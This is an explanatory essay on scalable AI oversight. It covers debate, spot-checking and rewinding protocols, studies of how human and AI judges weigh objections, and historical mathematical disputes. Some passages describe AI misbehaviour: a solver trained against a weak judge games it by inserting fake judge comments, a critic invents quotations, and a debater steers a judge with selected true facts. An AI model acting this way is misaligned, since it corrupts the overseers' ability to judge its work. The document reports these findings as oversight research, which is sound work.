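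### Drawing the next step by lottery

In October 2026 Li and colleagues published a simpler procedure for the same kind of argument. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob shows that the argument is too fragile, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with odds weighted by how the conclusion depends on each one. He has to understand how the subclaims fit together but doesn't need to know which are false.

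If ρ is 4 and Alice's claim is false, the lottery picks a false subclaim at least one time in four. After three rounds of splitting, it reaches a false small claim at least one time in 64. Running the debate 191 times therefore catches a false claim at least 95% of the time. If each split produces 99 subclaims, checking everything would mean judging 970,299 small claims. The guarantee holds for every individual question, and each side does best by being honest whatever the other does.

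Li and colleagues also prove that no procedure can do substantially better if it can only use human judgment by asking for it. The number of judgments must grow like ρ raised to the number of rounds of splitting. An argument that needs all 99 of its subclaims at every split has a ρ of 99, so such a procedure can't avoid checking nearly everything in it.

If Bob objects at the end that the argument is too fragile, his objection concerns only the argument, and the claim may well be true. If the judge never makes a mistake, a repetition that ends in a small claim the judge finds false shows that Alice was wrong somewhere, because an honest Alice who knows the right answers would win every time. A judge who wrongly faults 3% of true small claims would fault an honest Alice about six times in 191 repetitions, and she would get through all of them without a fault only about 0.3% of the time.

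### When the person checking makes mistakes

Zhang and colleagues include such mistakes in their theory of how one person can check an AI system's claim without help from a second system.

In one example, an AI system proposes a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. The organizer lists every requirement, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. She then draws one at random, asks the system for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If she draws the requirement about speakers and finds that Lee has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, no explanation can make the schedule valid. With J requirements, a schedule that has a conflict fails a random check with probability at least 1/J, provided she checks correctly.

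The organizer keeps a running evidence value that starts at 1. If she carries out a check correctly with probability h, a schedule with a conflict passes it with probability at most 1 − h/J, even if all her mistakes favor the system. After each pass, she divides the evidence value by 1 − h/J. She accepts the schedule when the value reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk she will tolerate of accepting a false claim. She rejects it as soon as a check fails, or if she reaches her limit on the number of checks without accepting it.

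Zhang and colleagues prove that this rule accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, however cleverly the system answers. They also prove that it accepts a true claim with at least the probability that the system answers adequately and the person checks correctly in every round, provided she can make enough checks to reach the threshold. That probability is the product of the chances for each round, so it falls as the review gets longer.

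With 100 requirements, an organizer who does 90% of checks correctly needs 332 passes to reduce the risk of accepting a false claim to 5%. If she chooses what to check at random only a fifth of the time and otherwise follows up whatever looks suspicious, she needs 1,663, because only the random checks count toward this guarantee. Her follow-up questions may well be good, but nobody can say how often they would expose a conflict, and the system's answers may have steered her toward them.

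The table shows the trade-off for a more careful organizer, who errs on 3% of checks. Its figures hold if the system always answers properly and any mistake on a sound requirement makes that requirement look like a conflict.

| Random checks | Chance of finding the one conflict among 100 requirements | Chance that a schedule with no conflicts passes every check |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 86% |
| 20 | 18% | 54% |
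| 100 | 62% | 5% |
| 308 | 95% | 0.01% |

After 20 checks, then, a schedule with no conflicts will have failed at least one nearly half the time. Even when the schedule has one conflict, about three quarters of the failures she reports are her own mistakes, because she far more often draws a requirement the schedule meets than the one it violates.

The timing of a failure also matters, because an objection that first appears late in a long review is often the checker's own mistake. Suppose an argument is either sound or has errors in a fifth of its steps, and the engineer wrongly rejects 3% of good steps and wrongly passes 3% of bad ones. The first step she checks is about seven times as likely to look wrong to her if the argument is flawed. But if 19 steps pass and the twentieth looks wrong, that sequence of results is about eight times as likely if the argument is sound, because an argument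 with that many errors would almost certainly have failed a check earlier.

Zhang and colleagues' rule rejects a claim at the first failed check, but the board could have a second person repeat every failed check and count only the failures that both people find. If their mistakes are independent, a sound claim then passes 20 checks 98% of the time instead of 54%. A real error that comes up in a check would be confirmed slightly less often, 94% of the time instead of 97% with one person. The second check doesn't help if both people misread the records in the same way.

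Better checks help more than longer reviews. To test whether a large table of numbers is the product of two others, a person can multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of zeros and ones and compare the results. A wrong product fails this test at least half the time, however small the error. Using assumed figures for human reliability, Zhang and colleagues calculate that five tests leave at most a 3.3% chance of accepting a wrong product, compared with 6.2% if the person does the full multiplication once. A correct product passes all five at least 91% of the time.

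In this scheme, "reject" means only that the person did not accept the claim. The reason might be a failed check, an unusable answer from the system or a lack of time, and the engineer should record it. If she ran out of time, her objection is no evidence about the rule. A failed check that somebody else has confirmed is a located objection, and usually a good one.

### Rewinding the system between questions

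Debate relies on at least one of the two systems arguing for the truth. That may be too much to assume if the same company trained both and neither is trustworthy. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) therefore introduces procedures for questioning a single system, but these require much more work from the person or program doing the checking.

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, reduce that work by saving an AI model's state, asking it a question, then restoring the saved state and asking a different question. Unlike a human witness, the model has no memory of the first question, so it can't adjust its second answer to fit its first.

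Suppose the system's conclusion depends on thousands of small judgments. The checker has the system compute a complete list of them and a record of how they lead to the conclusion, then saves the system's state. The checker asks about one entry, rewinds to the saved state, and asks about another, so a system that makes up answers as it goes can do no better than one that fixed its whole list in advance. The checker compares a random sample of the listed judgments with real human ones, and also tests whether the list leads to the claimed conclusion.

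The method works only for conclusions that would stay the same if a small share of the judgments changed. If that share is 5%, a conclusion can be false only if more than 5% of the judgments on the list are false, so a random sample of about 60 will include a false one 95% of the time. The method offers no such assurance for a conclusion that depends on a single judgment, and debates that require stability have the same limit.

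A false conclusion passes one run with probability at most a third, and passes five independent runs less than 0.5% of the time. In an experiment that used an image classifier in place of the human judge, the checker typically needed about 76 judgments, even when the full computation used 67 million. The guarantee fails if the model can store anything that the rewind doesn't erase, such as a note in a file. The water agency would therefore have to run the system on a machine it controls, with no outside connection.

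In theory, an honest system with the right answer always passes, so a failure shows that something is wrong with the answer or the record behind it. The board should repeat the question before drawing that conclusion. A person may have misjudged an entry, and many language models choose their words partly at random, so they can answer differently from the same saved state. If the system passes and the engineer still objects, the record probably wasn't invented, but she may be right about something it leaves out, such as the driftwood at the second gate.

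### True arguments that steer the judge

All of these procedures aim at a correct verdict, but a judge also forms other beliefs during a debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the debater who says so wins. But that debater also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage, and can choose true evidence that points that way. No one challenges this suggestion because the debate isn't about the cause.

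Holland and colleagues study the effect in doubly-efficient debate, where Alice predicts how people would judge each step. The judge has to tolerate small errors in her predictions because honest estimates also vary. Alice can use that tolerance to shift each prediction slightly up or down, depending on what she wants to convey about the other question. No single shift is large enough to lose her the debate, but the total information conveyed can grow with the number of rounds and with the square of the size of each shift. Shifts half as large therefore need about four times as many rounds to convey the same amount.

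Their partial remedy lets Bob challenge Alice's average error over a run of recent rounds, as well as her error in a single round. Because honest errors tend to cancel out and a steady push doesn't, a test over 100 rounds can detect a push about a tenth as large as a single-round test can. In their theorem, an honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while an Alice whose steady push exceeds the limit wins less than 1% of the time. The judge has to do more work, and the test doesn't catch a debater who only selects which true things to mention.

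The mathematics measures how much a transcript reveals about the other question, not how much a human judge comes to believe. Steering could still happen at the dam. The system could defend a sound rule using only true cases in which an operator opened a gate too late. The board would be right to approve the rule, but it might also conclude that it should replace its operators. If the engineer then said, "I accept the rule, but I don't like how you argued for it," none of these procedures would register an objection, because she no longer disputes the claim. Her complaint is no evidence against the rule, but the board should still ask for the cases the system left out before it decides anything about the operators.

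## What experiments with weaker judges have measured

Theorems about debate assume a judge who rules correctly on small claims, or who errs at a known rate. Experiments measure what judges do when AI systems try to change their minds. Estimating the comprehension rate c and the false-persuasion rate m requires knowing each judge's answer before the argument, whether the AI that opposed that answer was right, and the judge's answer afterwards. But most studies publish only how often judges ended up correct.

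Early experiments created a gap between debaters and judges by hiding a text from the judges. Michael and colleagues used stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words that only the debaters had read, and a judge who guessed would have scored 50%, as the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* explains. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. In 2024 Khan and colleagues found the same with AI debaters and hidden texts, and more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. Some of this gain probably came from the debaters showing the judge passages it couldn't otherwise see. When Kenton, Siegel and colleagues included tasks with nothing hidden, also in 2024, debate did not consistently beat a judge answering alone. The same year, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported that training debaters through self-play made judges more accurate,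 which earlier attempts at training debaters had failed to do.

### How often people held out against a right AI and a wrong one

Carro and colleagues published the most useful data for estimating c and m in October 2026. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten technologies that few people know well. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, constraining an existing market. The false one is that it funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. Each participant chose a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Most then read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, while others questioned a single copy. Participants then chose again, except for one group that answered a related question instead.

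The study kept 507 human judgments. Among the 92 people in the basic debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, it fell from 51.25% to 48.75%, a change well within what chance would produce.

In a debate, one of the two AIs always argues against the judge's first answer. Of the 54 judges who started with the false statement, and so were opposed by an AI that was right, 19 changed their minds, which puts c at about 0.35. Of the 38 who started with the true statement and were opposed by an AI that was wrong, 4 did, which puts m at about 0.11. The likelihood ratio of an objection that survived the debate was 0.89/0.65, or about 1.4.

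Two other groups read the same kind of debate and answered alone before discussing it with anyone. Adding them brings the total to 324 people. Of the 167 who started out wrong, 58 changed their minds, and so did 25 of the 157 who started out right. That gives a c of 0.35, an m of 0.16 and a ratio of about 1.3, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1.1 to 1.5 if participants are independent. An objection that survives a debate is therefore weak evidence that the AI is wrong. It would raise a 1% chance of error to 1.3%, or a 50% chance to 56%. A judge giving in was stronger evidence that the AI was right, because it cut the odds of error by more than half.

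Careless participants who simply picked again at random can't explain this result. They would have abandoned right and wrong answers equally often.

The consultancy data don't allow the same calculation, because the consultant sometimes argued for the answer the person already held and the published table doesn't separate those sessions. Of the 41 people who started out right, 18 switched, as did 16 of the 39 who started out wrong. If half of each group faced an opposing consultant and nobody else switched, c would be about 0.82, m about 0.88, and the ratio about 0.7. If people switched equally often whichever side the consultant took, the ratio would be about 0.95. Other assumptions would put it well above 1, so the study gives no usable likelihood ratio for consultancy.

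The statements also have a weakness. The researchers wrote them from reliable sources, but no specialist in the ten fields checked them.

### When accuracy falls but objections still carry information

Carro and colleagues also collected more than 75,000 judgments from AI judges. The table below shows the same calculation for five commercial models that read the debates without instructions about what to believe.

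| Judge | Accuracy before and after | Kept a right answer | Kept a wrong answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 79% | 145 of 162 | 23 of 28 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 86% → 85% | 160 of 171 | 19 of 27 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% → 90% | 166 of 168 | 17 of 30 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% → 96% | 184 of 184 | 8 of 14 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% → 91% | 169 of 180 | 6 of 16 | 2.5 |

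Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 less accurate, yet its ratio is slightly above 1. It started with 162 right answers and only 28 wrong ones, so it lost more by abandoning a tenth of the right answers than it gained by correcting nearly a fifth of the wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest ratio in the table even though its accuracy barely moved. Unlike the likelihood ratio, the change in accuracy depends heavily on how many judges start out wrong. A judge's remaining objections may therefore still be informative even when debate failed to help that judge. The ratios are rough because each rests on 14 to 30 initial errors and the models read each debate twice, with the order of the arguments swapped.

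These models already got most of the answers right, so to get more wrong initial answers, the researchers also wrote a true or false general view of the topic into each model's instructions. The ratios then fell to between 0.98 (Claude Sonnet 4) and 1.26 (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Claude mostly moved toward the view in its instructions. In 26 cases, Claude at first chose the true statement even though its instructions contained the false view, and after the debate it abandoned the true statement in 23 of them. The researchers had also instructed it to change its view if the debate gave strong reasons, so some of this may show how a model handles conflicting instructions rather than how it weighs arguments.

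Small open models tended to favor whichever argument came first, even with no implanted view. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42% of the time when it came second. For Gemma-3-4B the figures were 68% and 27%. An objection from either judge depends so much on the order of the arguments that a board should ignore it unless it survives in both orders.

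### What confidence adds

People who had read a debate were more accurate when they were more confident. Accuracy was 61.3% overall, 74.0% among judgments with a confidence of at least 75, and 75.0% at 85 or more, although only 27.6% of judgments were that confident. Going from 61.3% to 74.0% multiplies the odds that the judge is right by about 1.8. If the same increase applied to people who kept their first answer, a confident surviving objection would have a ratio of about 2.3 instead of 1.3. This is only a guess, because Carro and colleagues don't report confidence separately for those people.

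People who were less sure at the start gained about four points more accuracy from the debate than the others, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Confidence was much less useful after consultancy. It rose from 57 to 73, more than after debate, but accuracy did not change. An engineer who feels surer of her own view, or of the system's, after three rounds with a single system may have learned nothing about the rule.

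AI judges with an implanted view were more confident in answers that agreed with it. Claude was 10 points more confident in answers that agreed with its instructions, but only 3.5 points more confident in correct answers. When the instructions were false, Claude was less confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Gemma's confidence stayed above 93 even where its accuracy fell sharply.

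### Judges whom the others outvote

An objector is often the only person in a group who doesn't accept the claim. Carro and colleagues reproduced this with panels of three or seven AI judges that read a debate, answered, and then discussed it for three rounds. A judge in the minority objects to the majority's answer, so the same calculation applies, with the majority in place of the stronger reasoner.

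| Panel | Right minority judges who gave way | Wrong minority judges who came round | Ratio if the objection survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% | 0.90 |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% | 0.91 |
| Three judges from mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% | 1.10 |
| Seven judges from mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% | 1.23 |

In the uniform panels, judges who were right switched to the wrong answer more often than judges who were wrong switched to the right one, even though the judges who were right had started out more confident. A dissenter who held out was therefore slightly more likely to be wrong than a dissenter before the discussion. Mixed panels showed the opposite pattern. Only the difference between uniform and mixed panels of seven remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The mixed panels also gave their judges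 different demographic personas, so the mix of models may not explain the whole difference.

The result is consistent with the example of the letter from ten engineers who trained at the same school, because copies of one model also share blind spots. A mixed panel is more likely to include someone who can give the dissenter a new reason to change her mind, or who can see why she is right.

When uniform panels of three had to reach consensus, 54% of minority judges gave way, compared with 25% when they were free to disagree. The accuracy of the group decision fell from 49% to 44%. But the researchers counted panels that never agreed as wrong, and these panels, about 4% of the total, could account for much of the fall.

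People didn't gain from discussion either. Small groups who talked for three to ten minutes after reading a debate went from 63.0% correct to 62.2%, while their confidence rose by five points. Combining separate answers worked better. The researchers sorted people who had seen the same debate into groups of three, and the groups' majority answers went from 43.1% correct before the debate to 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by confidence raised the after-debate figure to 65.3%. If the water agency wants to know how many of its engineers object, it should collect their answers before they meet.

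### Letting the stronger side settle its own disagreement

If a weak judge struggles to choose between two experts, the experts can try to agree first. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, took 620 very hard multiple-choice questions on which two AI models disagreed and exactly one was right. Each model looked for the crux, the premise or step on which the disagreement depended, and then kept its answer or adopted the other model's. After up to five turns, a weaker model read the exchange and answered the question.

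Judges were right 62.1% of the time with this procedure, compared with 49.2% after a debate in which both models had to defend their first answers. Judges working alone were right about 20% of the time. When the researchers varied the judge for one pair of experts, the weakest judges scored 6.3 points higher with this procedure than with debate, and the stronger ones scored about three points lower.

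The judges contributed almost nothing to this result. The experts reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and the judge then adopted their answer in 605 of 607 cases, whether it was right or wrong. Jiang and colleagues call a shared wrong answer an "agreement trap". The weakest judges gained the most because they no longer had to judge. A judge who knew which expert in each pair was better, and always sided with that expert, would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than the procedure was. The researchers also assume that both models are honestly looking for the answer, which an overseer may be unsure of.

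The study's data on the experts are more useful here because they include whether each expert kept or dropped its answer at every turn.

| Expert | Kept a right answer | Kept a wrong answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 13% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 51% | 1.1 |
| GLM-4.6 | 41% | 31% | 1.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 73% | 52% | 1.4 |

GPT-4o dropped its answer about 86% of the time whether or not it was right, so its persistence gave the other model no evidence of whether the answer was correct. Kimi K2 often kept its answer, but its persistence was more informative because it kept its answer more often when it was right. These models were much closer in ability than the engineer and her system, and even so none of the ratios exceeds 1.4.

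### When a critic's objection helps the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested a simpler setup on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One model proposes an answer, a critic says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker judge who can see the whole problem accepts or rejects the answer. The study compared this with open consultancy, where the proposer defends its own answer without a critic.

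The critic helped in three of the five combinations of models. In those three, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers they rejected hardly changed. That makes a rejection better evidence of an error. If a judge rejects 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, a rejection has a likelihood ratio of 6. If a critic helps the judge reject 69% of wrong answers and still only 10% of right ones, the ratio rises to 6.9.

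In the two combinations where the critic made no difference, it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges had also largely stopped checking answers themselves. Among the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, the judge gpt-oss-20B had worked through the answer itself in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. It often summarised the critic's objection when it should have verified it. A board could easily make the same mistake with the engineer's report about driftwood if it recorded that the engineer and the system disagree but never opened the logbook.

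In these tests, further argument after the critic's first statement rarely changed the verdict. The judge reached the same verdict 94–99% of the time after hearing only that statement as after hearing the whole debate.

Researchers found by accident that sceptical instructions can make a judge object too much. They had originally told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through an example before deciding. In some debates where both models correctly said that an answer was right, the judge rejected it because of a counterexample it had made up, often with an arithmetic error. When the researchers removed the sceptical instructions, the smaller judge's score with a single consultant rose by about 8 points. An objection can therefore name a precise step and still result only from an instruction to be suspicious.

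### Does a wider gap make judges worse?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) varied the gap directly, using chess-style ratings. According to the summary in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, oversight succeeded less often across four games as the supervised system grew stronger. Debate succeeded most often at any given gap, but its success rate also fell. One would expect this decline if c and m move closer together as the gap widens, but the success rate alone can't confirm that they do, because an overseer might fail by accepting more flawed claims or by rejecting more sound ones.

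Other results suggest that an opponent helps most when the gap is neither very small nor very large. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate beats consultancy only if the judge's ability is above some threshold. Jiang and colleagues also found that debate suited their stronger judges better than their weaker ones. But in the programming study, debate's advantage shrank from 14 points to 3 when a model as strong as the debaters replaced the original judge, mainly because the better judge could spot wrong answers without help.

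The people in the October study don't quite fit this pattern. The gap between them and Claude Opus 4.5 was probably the largest in that study, yet they benefited when most of the AI judges didn't. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks. Someone who has never heard of Concorde can learn in one sentence that it carried passengers in 1976. The dispute at the dam is harder because the engineer would have to follow a long argument that uses unfamiliar ideas. A gap in ability may therefore do far more harm on a question that takes many steps than on one that a single fact can settle.

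### What happens when critics learn to win

Apart from the early attempts at training debaters, the AI systems in these experiments were not trained to win over a judge. Training changes their behaviour, because a system rewarded for convincing a judge will learn whatever convinces it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics with a weaker, unchanging Gemini model as the judge. In one version, a solver called Alice earned a reward whenever the judge accepted her answer. In the other, a critic called Bob argued against each answer and earned whatever reward Alice didn't.

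When Alice was alone with the judge, she learned to cheat by declaring problems flawed, using authoritative language, and inserting comments into her solutions as if the judge had written them. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her answers contained these fake comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The judge accepted more and more of her answers while fewer of them were right.

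With Bob present, the judge kept roughly its initial accuracy for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded her for truly correct answers. More importantly, her accuracy stayed near its peak as training went on.

Bob's objections became less informative over training. Early on he often conceded that Alice was right, but by the end he rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. The judge could then learn almost nothing from the fact that he objected, and had to rely on the specific problems he pointed to. Some of these were valid, such as steps Alice had skipped, but others were nitpicking about whether a problem referred to real or complex numbers.

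This balance depended on limiting Bob's critiques to 150 words. Without the limit, he wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, including the ones Alice had solved. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. The limit also has a drawback, since a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

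The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fifty words. Bob began inventing quotations from Alice's solutions and writing in capitals, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply to each critique slowed the judge's decline, and her accuracy almost matched what the stronger judge had achieved without a reply. The water agency therefore has reason to let the system answer the engineer's objection and to check any quotation against the original.

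Another test comes close to measuring c alone. The researchers gave Bob the correct verdicts during training and rewarded him for classifying Alice's solutions himself, which he learned to do well. When they instead rewarded him for convincing the judge of the true verdict, he improved much more slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge changed its verdicts too rarely or too erratically for Bob to learn from.

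### What the experiments leave open

All of these gaps are small compared with the one that worries AI researchers. The AI judges were usually smaller or older models related to the debater, with similar training and probably similar blind spots. Kenton and colleagues point out that people overseeing a superhuman system might fail in quite different ways. They also note that developers may well use each generation of models to judge the next, in which case the experiments resemble real oversight more closely than they seem to.

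These experiments used only questions with known answers, because otherwise nobody could count the errors. They therefore left out disputes about values, forecasts that nobody can check for decades, and claims that no human could have established without the AI. A surviving objection would be hardest to interpret for that last kind of claim.

Few studies track the objections themselves. A judge who picks one of two unfamiliar statements with 58 out of 100 confidence has an opinion, but hardly an objection in the engineer's sense, and may keep that opinion out of inertia. The October study checked that participants had paid attention, but didn't test whether they had followed the arguments or ask where they thought the losing side went wrong. The ratio of 1.3 therefore averages over people who found a flaw, people who only felt uneasy and people who couldn't follow the arguments. The grandmasters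 who studied AlphaZero's puzzles took a test of understanding, but nobody recorded their objections.

In a better study, researchers would ask people to state an objection, then randomly assign them to an explanation of a sound claim or a flawed one. They would then test people's understanding and ask whether they still objected, and why. In the large-gap case at the dam, where c is 0.15 and m is 0.1, researchers would need about 700 objections to sound claims and 700 to flawed ones for an 80% chance of detecting any difference between the two rates.

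## Mathematical disputes in which objections outlasted explanations

None of these experiments followed an objection for long. Mathematical disputes can run for decades, and mathematicians usually find out eventually who was right, so we can judge in hindsight how much weight an objection deserved at the time. Thousands of people rejected the correct answer to the Monty Hall problem. Carlos Simpson was right to reject a theorem that one of its authors went on believing for fifteen years. Mathematicians have still not settled the dispute over Shinichi Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture. Computers have now checked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that no person has followed.

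### Ten thousand letters about three doors

In September 1990 Marilyn vos Savant answered a reader's puzzle in *Parade*, an American magazine. A game show contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car and the other two goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat, then offers the contestant the last door instead. Vos Savant wrote that switching wins two times in three. By her estimate about 10,000 people wrote in, nearly 1,000 with PhDs, and most told her she was wrong. After she explained the answer a second time, 92% of the letters from the public and 65% of those from universities were still against it.

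Marilyn vos Savant was right that the contestant in the Monty Hall problem should switch doors. The contestant's first choice hides the car one time in three. The other two times, the host can open only one of the two remaining doors without revealing the car, so the car is behind the one he leaves shut.

Vos Savant read almost 3,000 of the letters, and nearly all the writers argued that two doors remain, so the chances must be even. They would be right if the host opened one of the other two doors at random. In 300 such games, the contestant's door hides the car 100 times, and the host then always reveals a goat. In the other 200 games, he reveals the car 100 times and a goat 100 times. A goat therefore appears in 200 games, and switching wins half of them. The letter writers had overlooked that the host knows where the car is. Statisticians later pointed out that the printed question did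 not require the host to open a losing door, but vos Savant reported that very few of the letter writers had raised this.

Because nearly everyone had made the same mistake, objections from a thousand PhDs were little more evidence than an objection from one, as with the ten engineers who trained at the same school. Asking what happens if the host forgets where the car is and opens a door at random would have exposed the mistake. Someone who had followed vos Savant's explanation would answer that switching no longer helps, while someone who hadn't would see no difference between the two games.

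Vos Savant asked schools to play the game with cups and a penny. By her later count, agreement with her answer had risen from 8% to 56% among the public and from 35% to 71% among academics. These figures give only a rough idea of the comprehension rate because different people wrote each time, but a little over half of the objectors in each group seem to have changed their minds.

Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians of the twentieth century, also needed to see the game played. His friend Andrew Vázsonyi told him the puzzle in 1995 and explained the answer with a decision tree, but Erdős did not accept it. He gave in only after Vázsonyi ran a computer simulation in which switching won about twice as often as staying. Even then he complained that he didn't know why, and he was satisfied only when the mathematician Ronald Graham gave him a reason.

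Anyone could have run this test in 1990. Winning 60 out of 90 games by switching is about 160 times as likely if the true chance of winning is two thirds as it is if the chance is one half. A sceptic can accept the result without following any argument about probability, but has to agree that the program plays the right game.

### A counterexample that pointed to no faulty step

Around 1990 Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published a theorem about homotopy types, which record the features of a shape that survive stretching and bending. They claimed that a fairly simple kind of algebra, in which paths combine by exact rules, can describe every homotopy type. In October 1998 Carlos Simpson posted an argument that no algebra of that kind can describe the surface of a ball. The ways of wrapping a two-dimensional sphere around that surface are linked to the ways of wrapping a three-dimensional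 one, and an algebra with exact rules cannot represent that link.

In a 2014 essay, Voevodsky recalled that Simpson had a counterexample but could not say where the proof went wrong, so it wasn't clear which paper contained the mistake. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar criticism and convinced each other that it did not apply. Voevodsky remained sure of the theorem until the autumn of 2013. He partly blamed the delay on mathematicians' reliance on reputation. Other researchers stopped using the theorem but did not come forward to challenge its authors.

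Simpson's objection did not identify which step of the proof was wrong. It gave a counterexample to the conclusion, but the argument for that counterexample was itself a research paper that few people could check. The objection still deserved a lot of weight, because the two papers' conclusions contradicted each other and exactly one had to be false. A reader who would have given each paper a 5% chance of being wrong, and so had no reason to prefer either, should have raised that chance to 50% for each after learning of the contradiction.

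Voevodsky was also confident because he and Kapranov had checked the point themselves. But two people who make a mistake together are likely to miss it together, so their check was not strong evidence. They could have learned more by working through their proof for the one shape Simpson had named. If Simpson was right, the proof had to fail at some definite step for that shape, and checking one shape is much easier than rechecking all of them. By 2013 Voevodsky had become a leading advocate of checking proofs by computer, partly because he had found a serious mistake in another of his papers.

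### Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture

The abc conjecture concerns whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. It compares c with the product of the different primes that divide any of the three. For 5 + 16 = 21, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, and their product, 210, is much larger than 21. For 1 + 8 = 9, the primes are 2 and 3, and their product, 6, is smaller than 9. The conjecture is that cases like the second are rare, in the sense that for any fixed power above 1, c exceeds the product raised to that power only finitely many times.

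In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University released four papers that claimed to prove the abc conjecture with a new theory, inter-universal Teichmüller theory. Many readers could not form an objection. Commenters on *ABC is Still a Conjecture* (Woit 2021) discuss an *Asahi Shimbun* report that even mathematicians "don't understand where they don't understand" the papers.

Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto in March 2018 discussing the theory with Mochizuki, and then wrote that the proof fails at Corollary 3.12 of the third paper, the inequality on which the result depends. The proof compares quantities that belong to separate copies of the same number systems. Scholze and Stix merged the copies and traced the comparison around a loop, much as someone might check exchange rates by converting money through several currencies and back. They found that the comparison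 is consistent only with an extra factor of j², which makes the inequality too loose to be useful.

Mochizuki (2018), in *Comments on the Manuscript by Scholze-Stix Concerning Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUTch)*, replied that this loop "never occurs in the proof". He said the proof keeps the two number systems apart and compares them inside a common container, which introduces some blurring. On his account, Scholze and Stix had found a contradiction only in a simplified theory of their own. He added that they understood many technical details but had very little idea of what the constructions were for.

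Scholze and Stix object to a specific step in Mochizuki's argument, and Mochizuki answers that the faulty step exists only in their reconstruction of it. Testing their understanding would normally help, but the two sides also disagree about how well the objectors understand the theory. Scholze and Stix wrote that Mochizuki had agreed they understood its substance well, and Mochizuki denies agreeing to this.

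Each side has also made a specific request of the other. Mochizuki asked Scholze and Stix to prove that a central definition stays the same when one merges the copies. Woit reports that Scholze has repeatedly asked for a diagram with certain properties, which Mochizuki should be able to produce if the objection is mistaken. An independent editor could have insisted on both answers before publication, but the papers appeared in 2021 in the journal of Mochizuki's institute. Woit argues that people outside the institute should have refereed them. Mochizuki counters in *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (2025) that Scholze and Stix have never published their manuscript in a refereed journal and have refused many offers of further discussion.

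Kirti Joshi, a mathematician at the University of Arizona, argues that Scholze and Stix should not have merged the copies, which really are different, but that Mochizuki never properly established the difference. In 2024 Joshi announced that his own theory fills this gap and completes the proof. Neither side accepted this. In a 2025 report that doesn't name Joshi, Mochizuki compared Joshi's preprints to a chatbot's hallucinations. Joshi's verdict is still some evidence against the original papers, because he is a specialist who thinks the approach can work, and he also found a necessary step missing.

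The weight of the Scholze–Stix objection depends on how likely such readers were to follow a sound version of the proof. Suppose a flawed proof would persuade them 10% of the time. If they would eventually accept 80% of sound proofs in neighbouring fields, their surviving objection has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 in favor of error. If this theory is so unfamiliar that they would accept only 20%, the ratio is about 1.1. Their expertise favors the higher figure, since Scholze is among the leading mathematicians in arithmetic geometry and Stix, as Woit points out, is an expert in anabelian geometry, on which the theory draws. Mochizuki's description of the theory also favors it, because in *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026) he calls its logical structure "rather simple", and simple logic ought to be easier to explain to experts. He answers that the critics have not studied the papers in enough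 detail, but that explanation becomes less plausible with each year that capable outsiders remain unconvinced.

The same report describes an attempt to write the theory in Lean. Mochizuki values Lean mainly for communication, because code would give other mathematicians a record of the argument that they couldn't misread. He began working with mathematicians who knew Lean well but knew little of his theory. He reports that their conversations had the same "utter hopelessness and frustration" as the wider dispute, though in a friendlier setting. He believes the code they wrote overcame this. In April 2026 the code was still a skeleton that he considered unready for release.

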